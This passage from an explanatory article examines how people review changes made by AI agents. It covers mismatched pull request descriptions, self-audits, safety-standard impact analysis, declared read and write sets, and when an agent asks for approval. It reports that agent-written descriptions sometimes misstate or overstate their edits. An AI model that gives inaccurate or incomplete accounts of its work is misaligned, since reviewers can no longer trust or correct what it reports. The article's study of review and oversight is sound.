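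Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Merging took an average of 55.8 hours for those with a mismatch and 16.0 hours for the others. However, GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. If Copilot's pull requests are excluded, the acceptance rates calculated from the study's figures are about 62% with a mismatch and 82% without, a much smaller gap.

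Mismatched descriptions were still associated with lower acceptance after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but this does not show that the descriptions caused the rejections. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This advice suggests that some of the pull requests were unfinished, and maintainers would probably have rejected those however the agent described them.

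The rate of 1.7% is also far below the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found for faulty work reports, but the two are hard to compare because the similarity score uses only broad features of the text and code. Neither figure measures completeness. A description that accurately lists the edits to the policy, the server setting and the FAQ would match the code perfectly, even though both omitted the audit procedure.

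A fluent explanation is also weak evidence, because the model writes it from the same context it used to make the edits. If the agent never opened the audit procedure, the explanation won't account for it either. The explanation can read just as smoothly whether the agent made three updates or five. Asking the agent to look again may help only a little, because the self-audits studied by Goel and colleagues found about a third of the unneeded code.

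A search term, a file version or a test result gives a reviewer something to check, which a claim like "All documents now reflect the new retention period" does not. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, proposes attaching such evidence to every accepted action. The evidence would include the checks run, the assumptions preserved, the parts left untested and the remaining risks.

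### Large changes and mixed purposes

Accurate information does little good if there is too much of it to read carefully. Goel and colleagues cite several older studies of changes written by people. Rigby and Bird (2013) and Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that reviewers favoured small changes with a single focus. Sadowski and colleagues (2018) found that larger changes took longer to review. Nagappan and Ball (2005) and Kamei and colleagues (2013) found that the size of a change helps predict defects.

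These studies observed ordinary software development and did not give reviewers large and small versions of the same change, so they can't show how many more errors a reviewer would catch in the smaller version. Large changes may have more defects partly because they contain more code or solve harder problems.

The evidence on changes that mix purposes is less direct. Herzig and Zeller (2013) found that these tangled changes distort defect data for researchers who study old commits, because a commit that fixes a bug can include files unrelated to the bug. Reviewers probably have similar trouble telling which edits belong to which purpose, but the finding does not establish this.

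For a team that wants small reviews, it makes more sense to split changes by purpose than by file. All the updates for log retention then stay together, and a spelling correction on the careers page goes separately. Splitting the log change into one review per file would make it harder to check, because someone who saw only the FAQ could not tell whether it agreed with the server. If 40 documents contain the same sentence about retention, the scope statement can cover them in one entry, which leaves the reviewer more time for the audit procedure.

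### Written impact analysis in safety-critical work

In some industries, engineers must write down the effects of a change before they make it. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, quote the rule in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. When a modification affects an earlier phase of the work, engineers must do an impact analysis to determine which software modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities they have to repeat.

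ISO 26262 adapts that standard for road vehicles. In its part on supporting processes (ISO, *Road vehicles*), a change request comes first, followed by an analysis, an evaluation, and then the change itself with its documentation. Engineers must also document the decision and the reasons for it (*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, 2020). Under a separate United Nations regulation on vehicle software updates, manufacturers must record the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect, and whether it affects the requirements under which the vehicle was approved (Zastrow, 2021).

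A US rule for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals is close to the statement for the log policy. The US Department of Energy (2004) reprints it in a handbook. Before any change, the employer's procedures must address:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- the time needed for the change
- who has to authorize it

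The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one.

Borg and colleagues studied a company that makes industrial control systems, where developers answer 12 written questions before they commit a change to the source code. The questions cover the modified files, the documents and user help that need updating, and the tests to run. None covers what the developer examined and found unaffected, or what the developer did not examine. A developer can therefore give a short answer to "Which documents need to be modified?" after a thorough search or no search at all.

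The researchers interviewed 14 of the company's engineers in Sweden and India, ten of them developers. The engineers did about one analysis a week on average and spent roughly 50 to 100 hours a year on the task. Their estimates of how long an average analysis took ranged from five minutes to two days, partly because they could not easily separate the analysis from understanding the problem. One senior developer thought the exploratory work would take almost as long without the formal analysis, so writing the analysis down may add fairly little time.

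The engineers' most common general difficulty was a lack of motivation, as they did not see why the analysis was worth doing so thoroughly. They also had more trouble with effects on requirements, documents and tests than with effects on code. One engineer did not know whether his answers were right and had nobody to check them. "I am the judge," he said. An agent that writes its own change statement is in much the same position.

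De la Vara and colleagues surveyed a much wider group, with 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 fields, including aerospace, railways and cars. Respondents reported how they traced the effects of a change to each type of item. "Fully manual" means reading documents and asking colleagues, without using tools.

| Changed item | Fully manual analysis |
|---|---|
| Source code | 31.5% |
| Requirements | 40.0% |
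| Safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) | 56.1% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68.1% |

The last row includes assumptions like the one about Ariane 4's trajectory, which no longer held on Ariane 5. Half of the respondents said tool support was insufficient in most or all of their projects. More experienced engineers had these difficulties almost as often as less experienced ones. The standards were little help because they require an impact analysis without explaining in detail how to do one.

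The survey also contains a hint of missed updates. A safety case typically refers to hundreds of other items, so changes elsewhere should often affect it. Yet 28.8% of respondents said that such changes had never affected the safety case or had done so in only a few projects. Engineers may have written the safety case after the other changes, or the changes may not have mattered to it. But de la Vara and colleagues suspect that many organizations do not update their safety cases properly.

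The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts and did not test whether their analyses found every effect. It is also ten years old, although *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) still describes the work as labour-intensive. *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* reports that inadequate written analyses have delayed products by months or even years, and that some products did not gain approval.

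Eclipse S-CORE, a current open-source project for car software, divides the work of finding what a change affects between written analysis and tests. Its *Process Requirements* describes a planned tool that traces recorded links outwards from each changed item but skips links to tests, because the project expects an affected test to reveal the problem by failing. The written analysis can then focus on dependencies that would otherwise break unnoticed.

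Writing the analysis before the change is risky for AI editors, because a short plan led the model to miss more updates in Kruthof's test. An early statement of scope should therefore stay open to additions, and the final version should describe what the agent actually did.

### Declaring what an agent read and assumed

Fu and colleagues propose a more formal statement that a program could check. Before each action, an agent would declare its read set (the items it relies on), its write set (the items it changes), its assumptions, the versions it depends on, the checks the action must pass, and what to do about a conflict. The proposal is for future systems, and the survey reports no test of it.

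Read and write sets would expose the stale read in the earlier example, in which an agent wrote a help page from an old log policy. Let R be an action's read set and W its write set. Actions A and B conflict if

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) ≠ ∅ or W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) ≠ ∅,

meaning that one of them changes something that the other reads or changes. The agent reads the policy and writes the help page, while the colleague writes the policy. The policy is in the agent's read set and the colleague's write set, so a program would report a conflict even though they edited different files.

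Three systems from 2026 already use parts of this idea to coordinate agents that work at the same time:

- *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system in which every write must include the file version that the agent expects. The system compares everything the agent has read with the current files. If something has changed, it rejects the write and returns a list of the outdated items.
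- *CoAgent* (2026) requires whoever adds a tool to declare what it reads and writes. A program cannot work this out from the command alone, because a command may set off changes to items that it does not name.
- *S-Bus* (2026) reconstructs read sets automatically, but needs explicit declarations when the work spans several subsystems.

Automatic records are safer than an agent's own account of what it read, but they don't include its assumptions. A record could show that the agent opened the log policy, but not that it assumed no signed contract promised more than 30 days. If the agent wrote that assumption down, a lawyer could correct it.

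Declared read and write sets also do not reveal dependents the agent missed. If the agent neither read nor wrote the audit procedure, the procedure is in neither set and no conflict arises. A reviewer who knows about the procedure could notice that it is missing from the read set, but could not tell from the list of differences alone whether the agent had read it.

### When the agent should ask

An agent that asks about every edit saves its user little work, while one that never asks may delete logs that the company has promised to keep. In a simple model, it is worth asking when

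p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong assumption, and c is the cost of asking. The model supposes that the person asked will give the right answer.

For example, a question might take five minutes of the manager's time. If there is a 20% chance that the manager would prefer "about a month" to "30 days" in the FAQ, and correcting it later takes two minutes, asking would save 0.4 minutes of correction on average, so the agent should choose the wording itself. If there is a 2% chance that the new contract clause is unacceptable, and sorting out the resulting contracts would take 100 hours, asking would save two hours on average, so the agent should ask.

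Agents may estimate p badly, because one that has missed a dependency has no reason to doubt its scope. A company can more safely base its rules on L, which it can assess in advance for each kind of action. Fu and colleagues suggest permission levels along these lines. An agent could read files freely, but would need more permission to edit shared files or use outside services, and a person's approval for actions that are irreversible or affect people outside the organization. The level would also depend on the setting, since a command that is harmless on a test server can do serious damage on a live one.

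The burden of asking probably grows with the number of questions. Engineers in the study by Borg and colleagues struggled to see the value of a task they did about once a week, and one spoke of filling in the form honestly, "without copy-paste", which may imply that others did not. Reviewers who receive dozens of trivial requests a day may start approving them unread. The chemical-plant rule limits this burden by exempting like-for-like replacements. A rule that sends every AI-assisted change to a senior engineer, like the one Amazon denies introducing, would take up senior engineers' limited attention with spelling corrections as well as contracts.

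With staged edits, an agent can collect most of its questions and ask them together, but questions that could change the work should come earlier. If the lawyer decides that existing customers' logs must stay on the server for 90 days, the company needs a separate retention period for each group of customers instead of one setting for the whole server. An agent that asked the lawyer only at the end would have to redo the server setting, the policy and the FAQ.
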